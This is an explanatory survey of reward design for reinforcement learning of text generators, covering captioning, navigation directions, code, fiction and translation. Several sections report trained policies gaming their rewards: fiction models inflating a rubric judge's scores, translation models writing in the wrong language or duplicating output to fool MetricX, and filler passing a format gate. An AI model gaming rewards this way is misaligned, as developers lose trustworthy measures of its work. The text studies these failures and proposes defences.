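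Adding the listener's loss with a weight of 1 improved every number in the table, including CIDEr. Luo and colleagues presume that the extra objective helped training escape poorer solutions. A weight of 10 raised people's success further but lowered CIDEr and BLEU below their levels after supervised training. On a separate set of images, a weight of 5 gave results between those of weights 1 and 10 for both CIDEr and people's success.

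Some captions also became less fluent at the higher weight. One pair of images showed planes in flight, and only the target had a sunset. The CIDEr-trained captioner wrote "a plane is flying in the sky". With a weight of 1, the caption also included "with a sunset", which a listener needs to tell the images apart. With a weight of 10, the caption began "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset" and never mentioned the plane.

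The listener did better with these captions than with human captions, while people did much worse, so the listener's results overstated how good the captions were. A second listener with the same design, trained separately, gave almost the same result (79.1%), so the policy had not just exploited the quirks of one network. However, the two networks could share weaknesses because they have the same design.

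The two rewards had opposite effects on colour words. SPICE, a score that compares the objects, attributes and relations mentioned in two captions, has a separate part for colour. CIDEr training lowered the colour score from 11.8 to 7.2, and the listener's loss with a weight of 10 raised it to 12.9. People often leave colour out of a description, so a caption written to match the consensus scores higher without it. But if one of two trains is red, the colour identifies it. The listener's loss also made captions more varied. For 5,000 images, the CIDEr-trained captioner wrote 2,640 different captions, and the one trained with the listener's loss at a weight of 10 wrote 4,471.

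### Captions more useful than their references

Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, left references out of the reward completely. Their listener was CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. It stayed frozen and had to find the target image $i$ among 100, the other 99 chosen at random. If $m(c,i)$ is CLIP's matching score, the reward is the log-probability of the right choice:

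$$R = \log \frac{e^{m(c,i)}}{\sum_{i'} e^{m(c,i')}}$$

A caption that fits all 100 images equally well earns $\log(1/100) \approx -4.6$, and one that fits only the target earns close to 0.

They applied this reward to captioners already trained with supervision on one of two datasets, COCO or Conceptual Captions. People wrote the COCO captions to describe the images. Conceptual Captions pairs web images with the alternative text from their pages, with the names of people and places replaced by general terms. That text often makes little sense away from its page.

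The listener reward made each captioner's captions less similar to the references on the dataset it had learned from. CIDEr fell only from 108.6 to 105.4 on COCO, but from 87.2 to 55.3 on Conceptual Captions. A developer judging by CIDEr would have rejected the Conceptual Captions captioner. Dessì and colleagues instead asked people to use its captions to find the target among 10 similar images.

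| Captions for Conceptual Captions images | CIDEr | CLIP's success, 100 images | People's success, 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written references | none | 81.6% | 42.8% |
| Captioner before reward training | 87.2 | 82.5% | 36.2% |
| Captioner after reward training | 55.3 | 94.4% | 47.6% |

People did best with the captions that resembled the references least. The gain of 11.4 points over the original captioner is convincing. The lead of 4.8 points over the references is less certain because it is only about one and a half standard errors, assuming that each of the 500 sets of images for each kind of caption counts as one independent judgment.

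In one example, the reference was "digital art selected for the #". The original captioner reproduced it exactly, which would earn the maximum similarity score, but the person picked the wrong image. After reward training, the captioner wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars", and the person picked the right one. Across the dataset, the adjectives most typical of the references included "new", "other" and "musical", while those most typical of the reward-trained captions were mostly colours.

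The reward-trained captions were sometimes false. One wrongly described an avatar as a bird but also mentioned its pink nose, which was enough for the person to find it. The listener reward encourages any detail that singles out the target, even if the rest of the caption is wrong. Such errors would be serious in a caption written for a blind reader.

Reward training also made captions more similar to the references in most tests on datasets the captioner had not been trained on. For example, it raised the COCO CIDEr score of the captioner trained on Conceptual Captions from 37.0 to 53.2. It apparently removed features specific to web text and left plainer descriptions, which are closer to what people write when asked to describe an image.

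These results are better than those of Lazaridou and colleagues, whose human listeners never did better with a retrained captioner than with the original, even when the listener used in training was frozen. CLIP had seen far more images and text than their listener, and it had to choose among 100 images instead of two, so a private code may have been harder to find. Dessì and colleagues also used a very small learning rate, which probably kept the captioner close to ordinary English. The quality of the reference captions matters too. In Luo and colleagues' test, human captions for COCO were much more useful to people than any trained captioner's, but Dessì and colleagues tested with people only on Conceptual Captions, where the references are poor.

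### Directions that people tried to follow

A caption has to influence only one choice by one listener, while a route description has to get someone through several steps in order. Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021) tested directions by having people follow them through photographic models of real buildings, in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*. They compared finished directions from several sources and did not train models on different rewards, so the results show which scores might make good rewards, but not what a policy would learn from them.

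Two of the sources were neural networks, Speaker-Follower and EnvDrop, trained on a collection of human directions called Room-to-Room. Another, Crafty, filled in templates using a list of nearby objects. The researchers also collected new directions from people and corrupted them in three ways:

- swapping direction words, such as "right" for "left"
- swapping the rooms and objects mentioned
- deleting, repeating or reordering steps

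Three people followed each set of directions on each of 340 routes. The text scores compare the directions with three references from Room-to-Room.

| Source | People who reached the goal | Average words | BLEU | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.1% | 54 | 9.9 | 6.7 | 21.0 |
| People, steps changed | 62.6% | 52 | 9.8 | 7.4 | 20.1 |
| People, direction words swapped | 58.9% | 55 | 8.2 | 5.7 | 19.4 |
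| People, rooms and objects swapped | 51.3% | 55 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 17.8 |
| EnvDrop | 47.7% | 22 | 24.5 | 49.3 | 20.2 |
| Crafty | 43.6% | 71 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 12.0 |
| Speaker-Follower | 42.3% | 25 | 23.3 | 40.1 | 18.7 |

Even with the corrupted human directions, more people reached the goal than with either network's directions, but the networks' directions scored by far the highest on BLEU and CIDEr. The networks had learned the brief style of Room-to-Room, while the new human directions were more than twice as long, so many of their n-grams did not appear in the references.

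The corrupted directions came from the same texts as the originals, so differences in style don't explain their scores. Changing the steps lowered the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, but BLEU fell by only 0.1 and CIDEr rose. Swapping the direction words lowered the success rate by 16.2 points and BLEU by 1.7. Nearly 59% of people still arrived, perhaps because they could look around and notice that a direction made no sense. They took an average of 61 seconds, compared with 54 for the original directions.

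To compare the scores more systematically, Zhao and colleagues calculated Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, −1 when they disagree on every pair, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Across the sources, BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr did not show the expected relationship with people's performance. SPICE did, with a τ between 0.44 and 0.78 for a measure of success that also rewards taking a short path. For the plain success rate the range was −0.06 to 0.61, so the evidence there is weaker. (These are 90% confidence intervals.)

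A reward has to compare individual outputs, and SPICE was little use for that. For single directions written by the two networks, its τ with success was between 0.00 and 0.05, and BLEU's was between −0.03 and 0.02. Scores based on learned models did better:

- BERTScore reached 0.19 to 0.24.
- The average result of three trained followers, programs that try to walk the route, reached 0.21 to 0.27.
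- A network trained to tell matching directions and routes from corrupted ones reached 0.22 to 0.27 without needing a reference.

These correlations are still modest. The model-based scores also failed to rank the different sources reliably, probably because the models were trained on Room-to-Room, which is unlike the templates and longer human directions. Zhao and colleagues suggest using their matching network as a reward, but a policy trained on it could move away from the kind of text the network scores reliably.

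### A frozen follower in place of people

A newer study, *VTInstructor* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found closer agreement between text scores and success. Its 8-billion-parameter model was trained to write directions from first-person video. CorrectNav, a direction-following model whose weights were kept fixed, was tested on these directions, the official human ones and those written by 12 general-purpose models. An attempt succeeded if CorrectNav stopped within three metres of the goal.

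| Source of directions | Follower's success | BLEU | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTInstructor | 63.3% | 0.320 | 0.245 |
| Official human directions | 61.6% | none | none |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 48.6% | 0.131 | 0.180 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 48.5% | 0.166 | 0.167 |
| Grok 4 | 45.5% | 0.084 | 0.160 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45.2% | 0.113 | 0.174 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.9% | 0.088 | 0.146 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.2% | 0.121 | 0.151 |
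| GPT-5.4 | 35.9% | 0.075 | 0.144 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.4% | 0.085 | 0.137 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 31.1% | 0.080 | 0.115 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 30.2% | 0.100 | 0.109 |
| GLM-4.6V | 29.9% | 0.120 | 0.122 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.7% | 0.084 | 0.119 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that text scores and success are positively correlated, but they don't give a coefficient. Among the 12 general-purpose models, the rank correlation with success varies widely by score, from 0.92 for SPICE to 0.45 for BLEU and 0.22 for CIDEr. SPICE was also the best text score at ranking sources in the earlier study, so the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest.

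Yang and colleagues acknowledge that success rates from a single frozen follower can't show that their directions are better than human ones. Using only one follower could also make text scores look more useful than they are. CorrectNav probably learned from directions in the style of the references. If so, it will follow that style best, and the same style earns higher n-gram scores. A person might do equally well with directions in another style.

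The follower may also exaggerate some faults in the directions. With Claude Opus 4.6's directions, it came within three metres of the goal at some point in 48.8% of attempts but stopped there in only 21.7%. Many of those directions apparently led it to the right area without making clear, at least to this follower, where to stop.

After supervised training, Yang and colleagues trained VTInstructor with GRPO, using an n-gram reward that combined BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and CIDEr. This raised BLEU from 0.308 to 0.320 and SPICE from 0.238 to 0.245. They don't give the follower's success rate before this stage, so the high rate in the table doesn't show that the reward helped. The supervised training on similar routes, or the path markings they drew on the video frames, may account for most of it. They chose text scores because running a follower during training would have taken too much computation,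 and they suggest adding its successes and failures to the reward in future.

### Correct programs that don't match

For computer programs, the follower is the computer, which can't guess what the writer meant. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They used it to evaluate Codex, an early code-writing model, and calculated each program's BLEU score against a reference solution. For each problem, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped substantially, and incorrect programs often scored higher. *VerilogEval* (2023) found a similar overlap for code that describes computer hardware.

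One HumanEval problem asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. Suppose that the reference is the line `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, which has ten tokens if each bracket and symbol counts as one. A program that replaces the plus with a minus is wrong for every list except an empty one. Its smoothed BLEU is 0.70, the same as the reply with the wrong train time, because the changed token affects equally many n-grams. A program that only renames `i` to `x` is correct. It has eight matching tokens, five matching pairs, two matching triples and no longer matches, so its score is

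$$\left(\tfrac{8}{10}\cdot\tfrac{6}{10}\cdot\tfrac{3}{9}\cdot\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^{1/4} = 0.02^{1/4} \approx 0.38$$

BLEU can nevertheless rank whole models well. Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, tested ten models on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The rank correlation between BLEU and the share of problems solved, calculated from the published averages, is 0.99 on HumanEval and 0.90 on MBPP. Better models tend to write code that is both more correct and more like the references. But in reward training, all the programs in a group come from the same model, so a correlation across models doesn't help.

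Naik found that CodeBERTScore, a version of BERTScore for code, had a correlation of only 0.16 with whether individual programs passed the tests. It correlated much more strongly (τ = 0.72) with how few characters would have to change to turn the program into the reference. A programmer who plans to correct the code by hand may care about needing few edits, but that is a different goal from code that works.

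### Five rewards for the same code models

These comparisons suggest that similarity would be a poor reward for code, but a training experiment in May 2026 had more complicated results. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two diffusion language models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, on five different rewards. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right.

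| Reward | How it scores a program |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 if the output contains any code that a script can extract |
| Syntax | 1 if the code follows the grammar of Python |
| Static check | A rating from Pylint, a program that looks for undefined names, unreachable code and poor style without running anything |
| Similarity | Resemblance to a reference program in tokens and structure |
| Test execution | The share of tests that the code passes |

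The similarity reward is not BLEU. It compares runs of one to three tokens, weighted by rarity as in CIDEr, and it also compares the programs' syntax trees, which represent how the parts of a program fit together:

$$r = 0.3\,\cos(\text{token } n\text{-grams}) + 0.7\,\cos(\text{tree features})$$

The tree features count each type of element and each pairing of an element with its parent, and record the depth of the tree. Renaming a variable leaves the structural part unchanged, which fixes one of BLEU's faults. Swapping a plus for a minus changes only four of the counts, so this reward still scores a program with that error as nearly right.

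Each run used a GRPO-style method with ten programs per problem and went through the training problems once. After training, Ouyang and colleagues generated three programs for each test problem and counted the problem as solved only if all three passed every test. LiveCodeBench is the hardest of the three test sets.

| Model and reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder, test execution | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
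| DiffuCoder, format | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| DiffuCoder, syntax | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |
| DiffuCoder, static check | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| DiffuCoder, similarity | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |
| Dream-Coder, test execution | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |
| Dream-Coder, format | 68.3 | 60.9 | 8.1 |
| Dream-Coder, syntax | 67.5 | 61.9 | 7.7 |
| Dream-Coder, static check | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |
| Dream-Coder, similarity | 70.3 | 62.5 | 7.5 |

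Similarity beat test execution in four of the six comparisons, including all three for Dream-Coder. The static check beat test execution in five, and it took 9.4% less time per step for DiffuCoder because it didn't run tests.

The most likely reason is that test execution gave the model too little to learn from. DiffuCoder's scores in the table come from training on roughly the hardest third of the problems, where nearly every sampled program failed, so most groups contained no useful differences in reward. Showing the model part of the reference solution during training made success more common. With half of the solution revealed from the start, DiffuCoder trained with test execution scored 68.9 on HumanEval, higher than with any reward in the table. The tests were therefore a reasonable target once the model could sometimes pass them.

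It is less clear whether the similarity reward taught the models anything. The format reward checks only that the output contains some code, and it quickly reaches its maximum and then gives almost no signal. Yet DiffuCoder trained with the format reward scored nearly as high on HumanEval as it did with the similarity reward, and slightly higher on LiveCodeBench. Ouyang and colleagues don't report the models' scores before reward training. If DiffuCoder already solved about 65% of HumanEval, the similarity reward may have changed little, and training on test execution may have made the model worse.

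Each result also comes from a single run, and one pair of runs suggests that chance could matter a great deal. With the format reward added to test execution, DiffuCoder scored 48.0 instead of 53.9 on HumanEval and 8.9 instead of 14.9 on LiveCodeBench. The addition should hardly affect GRPO once nearly all outputs contain code, because a score shared by the whole group cancels out. Either the format reward had a large effect early in training, or two nearly identical runs can differ by about six points.

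The difficulty of the training problems affected which reward worked best. Ouyang and colleagues grouped the problems by how often an existing model solved them. After training on the easy problems, DiffuCoder scored 63.2 on HumanEval with similarity, its best result there with any single reward. Training with similarity on the hard problems gave a higher score, 65.7, so the advantage of similarity on easy problems was only relative to the other rewards. On problems of medium difficulty, mixtures of rewards gave the best results on MBPP and LiveCodeBench.

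When training used the same problems as in the table, every mixture of rewards lowered DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench result, from 14.9 with test execution alone to between 8.4 and 10.8. For Dream-Coder, a mixture of all five rewards raised the LiveCodeBench result from 3.6 to 11.1. Combining test execution with format, syntax and similarity gave Dream-Coder 70.9 on HumanEval and 62.5 on MBPP, equal to its best single-reward result on each.

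During training, the total reward rose as more terms were added, but the share of tests passed hardly improved. The policy was mostly gaining the easy points. A developer who monitored only the total would have thought training was going well.

### Different wordings and single errors

A similarity reward ranks a correct output above a wrong one if the correct output's different wording lowers its score less than the wrong output's mistake does. In the Python example, renaming a variable lowers the BLEU score by 0.62 and reversing the calculation lowers it by 0.30, so the wrong program scores higher.

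How often this happens depends partly on how many wordings are acceptable. Radiology reports allow few, and an n-gram reward worked well there even though a missing "no" reverses a diagnosis. A programming problem has many correct solutions. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), whose *CodeRL* used the same four reward levels as PPOCoder, consider BLEU more suitable for completing a short piece of code than for writing a whole program. The surrounding code leaves fewer ways to finish a line.

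The risk of a similarity reward also depends on how much harm one wrong token does. Captions can vary as widely as programs, but a person could still find the avatar that was wrongly called a bird, because the rest of the caption gave enough clues. People following a route sometimes recovered from a wrong "left", though many got lost. A program with a minus in place of a plus fails almost every test. A similarity reward is therefore riskiest when many wordings would work and one wrong token can make the output useless.

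## Choosing, combining and checking rewards

The experiments suggest five questions to answer before choosing a reward. The answers often call for more than one reward, and combining rewards poorly can cancel the benefit of choosing good ones.

### Five questions about the task

1. Can a program, a model or a person check whether the text did its job? If the check is cheap enough to run on hundreds of thousands of outputs, completion should be the main reward, because it gives full credit to correct wordings that no reference contains. If the starting policy almost never succeeds, supervised training or easier inputs should come first.
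2. Are there good references, preferably several for each input? If so, the developer should first train on them with supervision and keep the result as a baseline. A similarity reward may add little to it, as in Chang and colleagues' experiments. If the references are poor, imitating them more closely won't help.
3. How many wordings would do? An n-gram score suits tasks with few, such as radiology reports. If there are many, a learned metric or a judge should carry much of the weight.
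4. What does one wrong token cost? If a wrong digit makes the output useless, the reward needs a separate check of that digit.
5. Do people have to read the text? If so, a task reward needs something to keep the language ordinary, and the final test needs human readers.

| | Booking assistant | Literary translation | Bug fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable outcome | Yes, from the database and the reply | No | Yes, by running tests |
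| References | One human reply per turn | One or a few translations | One accepted fix |
| Acceptable wordings | Many | Very many | Many |
| Cost of a wrong token | High for times, names and prices | Usually low, but high for a lost "not" | Often total |
| Readers | Customers | The public | Programmers |
| Main reward | Task completion, with a penalty for false statements | N-gram score plus learned metric, or a judge | Pass/fail tests |

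For the booking assistant, success should require both the right booking in the database and a reply that states it correctly. Human replies are useful for supervised training. Similarity to them can also help choose between successful replies, but a high similarity score shouldn't make up for a wrong time.

Two good literary translators would word most sentences differently, so a high weight on BLEU would push the policy towards one translator's style. A developer could start with supervised training, add a mixed reward, and ask bilingual readers to compare the results. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model in roughly this way. On Chinese web novels, the model averaged 57.86 across BLEU and two learned metrics, compared with 55.96 for supervised training on about as many examples. This is weak evidence of better translation, because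 the reward included two of those three scores.

For the bug fix, a patch should pass a test that reproduces the bug and every test that passed before. The reward should not depend on resemblance to the accepted patch, since a different patch may work and a nearly identical one may fail. If the policy's patches almost never pass, showing it part of the solution during training is a better first step than rewarding resemblance. Among patches that pass, a static check can be used to reward readable code.

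### Rubrics and how policies game them

When a task has no checkable outcome, a developer can write a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether a story has a clear plot. A language model acting as a judge scores the output against the rubric, usually from 0 to 1. The policy can learn to produce text that the judge scores too highly.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short fiction with such a reward. The reward climbed almost to its maximum, but a separate judge's preference for the trained model's stories over the original model's did not consistently increase as training continued. The stories repeated more phrases, and some contained stray non-English tokens. When the researchers trained each model on a single criterion, performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after about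 100 steps and then declined.

Their remedy has two parts. The judge compares stories in pairs, and each story's reward is the share of the other stories in its group that it beats:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[\text{judge prefers } y_i \text{ to } y_j]$$

Training also starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. The table shows how often a separate judge preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's.

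| How the judge works | Whole rubric from the start | Criteria added one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each story | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Compares pairs | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the gain came from comparing pairs. Three professional annotators also preferred the final model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, though they did not compare the final model's stories with those from the model trained on fixed scores. On health questions, scoring single answers led to an improvement of 13.4%, almost as much as the 14.6% from comparing pairs. Motwani and colleagues suggest that this is because health criteria, such as whether a reply lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to verify. A developer should therefore make each criterion as specific as possible.

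When rewards come from comparing pairs, the average reward can't show whether the policy is improving. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average in a group is always 0.5. Measuring progress therefore requires an outside evaluation.

### Weighted sums

The simplest way to combine rewards is to multiply each by a weight and add them up. GRPO learns from differences between outputs, so a reward's influence depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight. If reward $k$ has weight $w_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ within a group, its influence on the sum is proportional to $w_k\sigma_k$. In a numerical example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), one of three rewards supplies 91% of the variance that GRPO uses to scale the advantages, because its numbers are larger.

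Suppose, for example, that a developer scores the three replies about the Cambridge train by adding BLEU to a pass/fail task reward, with a weight of 1 on each. Some programs report BLEU from 0 to 100 and others from 0 to 1. Across the three replies, BLEU's standard deviation on the 0-to-100 scale is about 20, while the task reward's is 0.47.

| Output | Sum, BLEU from 0 to 100 | Sum, BLEU from 0 to 1 | Each reward normalised, then added |
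|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong time | +0.98 | −0.49 | +0.27 |
| B, right time and platform | −1.37 | +1.39 | +0.04 |
| C, no time | +0.39 | −0.91 | −0.31 |

On the larger scale, the task reward has almost no effect and training discourages the only correct reply. On the smaller scale, B scores much higher.

*GDPO* (2026) removes the effect of scale by normalising each reward within the group before adding them, then rescaling the total across the batch. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *Two is better than one* (2026) found that accuracy stayed at its peak with separate normalisation but peaked early and drifted down with a plain sum. Separate normalisation also preserves more information. As *BalCapRL* (2026) points out, ordinary GRPO treats two outputs identically if their weighted sums are equal, even when one is strong on the first reward and the other on the second.

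In the last column of the table, normalising gives BLEU as much influence as the task reward, and the reply with the wrong time gets the highest advantage. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation helps when a reward is reliable but does harm when its values are noisy and close together. BLEU scores for eight similar replies are often noisy and close together.

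Adding several similar rewards causes another imbalance. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that positively correlated rewards reinforce each other in the sum. For example, adding BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR to one task reward largely counts word overlap three times.

It is safer to put every score on a scale from 0 to 1, measure how much each varies among the starting policy's outputs, and then set the weights. If the task reward's weight is greater than the largest possible difference in similarity, every success scores higher than every failure.

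### Scoring similarity only among successes

Even with that weighting, a plain sum still ranks the failures by similarity. If every reply in a group gives the wrong time, training favours the one that copies the reference most closely. A task gate prevents this. With $s(y)$ for similarity and $\beta$ for a small weight, the reward is

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the output fails} \\ 1 + \beta\,s(y) & \text{if it succeeds}\end{cases}$$

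In the train example, A and C now get 0, and the advantages are the same as under pass/fail. If the policy also samples an exact copy of the reference, the copy and B both get positive advantages even with $\beta = 1$, and the copy's is larger.

The gate does not help when every output fails. When every output succeeds, the rewards differ only in similarity, and GRPO magnifies that difference. In a group containing only B and the exact copy, B gets an advantage of −1 however small $\beta$ is. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this, and with $\beta = 0.1$ B's advantage is only about −0.04.

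*MT-R1-Zero* gates its reward on format. A translation outside the required tags gets −3, and one inside them gets 1 plus its quality score. Some of the models it tested passed the gate by writing filler where the reasoning should go, which shows that a policy can game the gate too.

### KL penalties and supervised updates

A sum or a gate does not keep the language readable unless one of its terms measures readability. Language-model and image-matching terms can help, as they did in the French–English–German experiment. Alternatively, one can restrict how far the policy moves or keep training it on human text.

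Recent results for the KL penalty are mixed. Ye and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 0.05 in translation. The average of their three quality scores was highest at 0.005, but all the settings scored within half a point of one another. In *MT-R1-Zero*, quality improved about as much without the penalty. In fiction, adding a penalty reduced the preference for the trained model from 73.9% to 50.5%, so the policy was hardly better than the one it started from. A developer has to tune the weight for each task and shouldn't expect the penalty to stop reward hacking by itself.

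Supervised updates directly train the policy to keep writing as people do. A developer can alternate them with reward updates or add the two objectives together at every step. More supervision keeps the language more natural but usually limits the task score, as it did for the booking policies.

### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, proposed a method that needs no human text after the initial supervised training. It starts with a speaker and a listener, called the students, and repeats five steps:

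1. Copy both students to make a teacher speaker and a teacher listener.
2. Train the two teachers together on the task for a limited number of steps.
3. Have the teacher speaker write messages for a set of inputs, always choosing the most probable next word.
4. Train the student speaker to imitate those messages, again for a limited number of steps.
5. Keep the student speaker fixed while the student listener learns to use its messages.

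The short imitation stage acts as a filter because a student picks up the regular parts of the teacher's language more easily than its odd inventions. Useful changes therefore survive, while many of the oddities disappear. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

Lu and colleagues tested this on the French–English–German translation game, again using BLEU to measure drift in the English and success in the German.

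| Training | Change in German BLEU | Change in English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker fixed, listener trained | +5.3 | 0 |
| Both trained on the task | +11.3 | −10.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | about 0 |

They also compared seeded iterated learning with adding a supervised objective to the task objective. With a small supervised weight, the German improved by 11.8 points but the English drifted. Larger weights stopped the drift, and the English could end up 1.2 points better than with that method, but the German was 0.9 to 3.6 points worse.

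If the teachers train too briefly, imitation keeps interrupting progress on the task, and if they train too long, their language has already drifted by the time the student imitates it. The procedure also protects the language only while it is in use. When the researchers stopped it and continued with ordinary task training, the English began to deteriorate at once while the task score kept rising.

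In the follow-up paper *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) ran the supervised mixture for longer. Its English suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps, just as the supervised and task objectives began to push the speaker's parameters in opposite directions. A larger supervised weight only delayed the collapse. Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but its speaker gave lower probabilities to human translations. Adding the supervised objective to the teachers' training avoided the collapse, partly corrected this weakness and gave the best English BLEU.

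The first study used small recurrent networks and one-sentence captions. Its stages should carry over to a large language model, but these results don't show that the benefits would.

### BLEU as an anchor in translation

Translation is a good test of mixed rewards because it has references, many acceptable wordings and no simple check of success. *MT-R1-Zero* trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on BLEU, on COMETKiwi (a learned metric that compares the translation with the source, without a reference), or on the sum of the two. None of these rewards included XCOMET, another learned metric.

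| Reward | English to Chinese: BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | Chinese to English: BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 | 18.2 | 68.3 | 85.0 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 23.6 | 65.4 | 82.1 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 | 16.6 | 71.7 | 86.1 |
| Sum of both | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 | 24.0 | 70.8 | 86.2 |

Training on BLEU alone barely improved XCOMET in one translation direction, lowered it in the other, and tended to produce literal translations. Training on COMETKiwi alone lowered BLEU but gave the highest XCOMET for translation into Chinese. Training on the sum of the two kept most of the gain in the learned metrics and even gave a slightly higher BLEU than training on BLEU alone.

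Ye and colleagues saw the same fall in BLEU when they trained on a learned metric alone. They call it reward hacking and say the policy wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. When they added BLEU to the reward, both BLEU and the learned metrics rose. However, a fall in BLEU does not prove that translations are getting worse. In *MT-R1-Zero*, BLEU for translation into Chinese fell by 8 points while XCOMET rose by nearly 10. XCOMET could share COMETKiwi's faults, so someone has to read the translations to find out whether they got worse.

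Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, used BLEU to stabilize a reward model that they retrained as the policy changed. The reward model learned to tell the policy's translations from those of a stronger translator, and in one version it also learned to predict BLEU. Without BLEU prediction, the English-to-Chinese BLEU score fell from 33.3 after the first round of training to 30.1 after the third and last, while COMETKiwi rose from 69.6 to 71.9. With it, BLEU rose from 34.8 to 39.4 and COMETKiwi from 69.1 to 72.6. English-to-German translation, which was not part of the training, still became worse in both versions.

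BLEU works better as an anchor for a learned metric than as the only target, because the two make different mistakes. BLEU undervalues good paraphrases, which the learned metric can score highly. The learned metric may overrate a vague sentence or a copy of the source, but BLEU gives such outputs low scores because they share few n-grams with the reference. A policy therefore can't easily exploit both faults at once. The combination is still weak against errors that both metrics miss, which may include a single wrong number.

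### Repairing a gamed quality estimate

Many language pairs have no reference translations to anchor the reward. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) trained translation models on untranslated text. The reward was MetricX, a learned metric that estimates quality from the source and the translation. With this as the only reward, the model wrote in the wrong language 92% of the time, despite a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A much smaller model learned to write its translation twice. MetricX can also take a reference as input, and it apparently treated the second copy as one.

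Their method, WALAR, adds two checks. A program first identifies the language of the output, and the wrong language gets −25, the lowest possible MetricX score. If the language is right, the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{MetricX}} + 20\,F_1$$

Here $F_1$ measures how well the words of the source and the translation correspond. A word-alignment model links words with similar meanings. Precision is the number of links divided by the length of the translation, so padding lowers it. Recall is that number divided by the length of the source, so omissions lower it. The method first removes passages in another language, because copied source words would otherwise align perfectly.

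| Reward | Wrong language | Tokens per translation | BLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| All three (WALAR) | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |
| Human references | 0% | 62 | none | none |

The BLEU and XCOMET figures are for translation out of seven representative languages, and output in the wrong language receives the minimum XCOMET score. The version without word alignment had the best XCOMET score, but its translations were too long and its BLEU was lower than before training. Liu and colleagues tried different weights on alignment and chose 20, which gave the highest BLEU, although the learned metrics were better at lower weights. BLEU was therefore an anchor here too, but it was used to select the weight instead of to train the policy.

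Human judges supported the result. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred WALAR's translation in 42% of cases and the original model's in 24%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. The rest were ties.

### Testing a similarity reward

A developer can test a similarity reward before training by taking a few hundred good outputs and making two altered versions of each. One is made wrong by changing a number, swapping two names or removing a negation, and the other is a correct paraphrase. The paraphrase should score higher than the wrong version, because training will compare outputs like these. Checking only that the wrong version scores lower than the original isn't enough, since almost any changed word lowers an n-gram score. In the train example, BLEU fails this test. If a reward often fails, the developer should add a check of the affected details or use another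 reward.

The next test is to score a generator that never receives the input. If it scores nearly as high as a real system, most of the reward comes from stock phrases. In the radiology experiments, a generator without the X-ray scored close to the trained systems on some measures. A developer can run a quick version of this test by pairing each input with the output written for a different input.

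### Testing a policy trained on a task reward

The most important test is to score the policy's outputs with a different checker. For code, this means tests that the policy never trained on, and for captions or directions, it means a new listener. The new checker should differ from the original in design and training data, because similar checkers can share faults. In one example from *Mending the Holes*, MetricX and XCOMET both gave a high score to Korean output when the task called for Chinese.

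Human readers should then do the same task as the listener, without knowing which system wrote each text. Some of the texts should be human-written, to show what success rate is realistic. Small samples can mislead. If people succeed about 70% of the time, it takes roughly 670 independent judgments per system for a 5-point difference between two systems to be twice its standard error.

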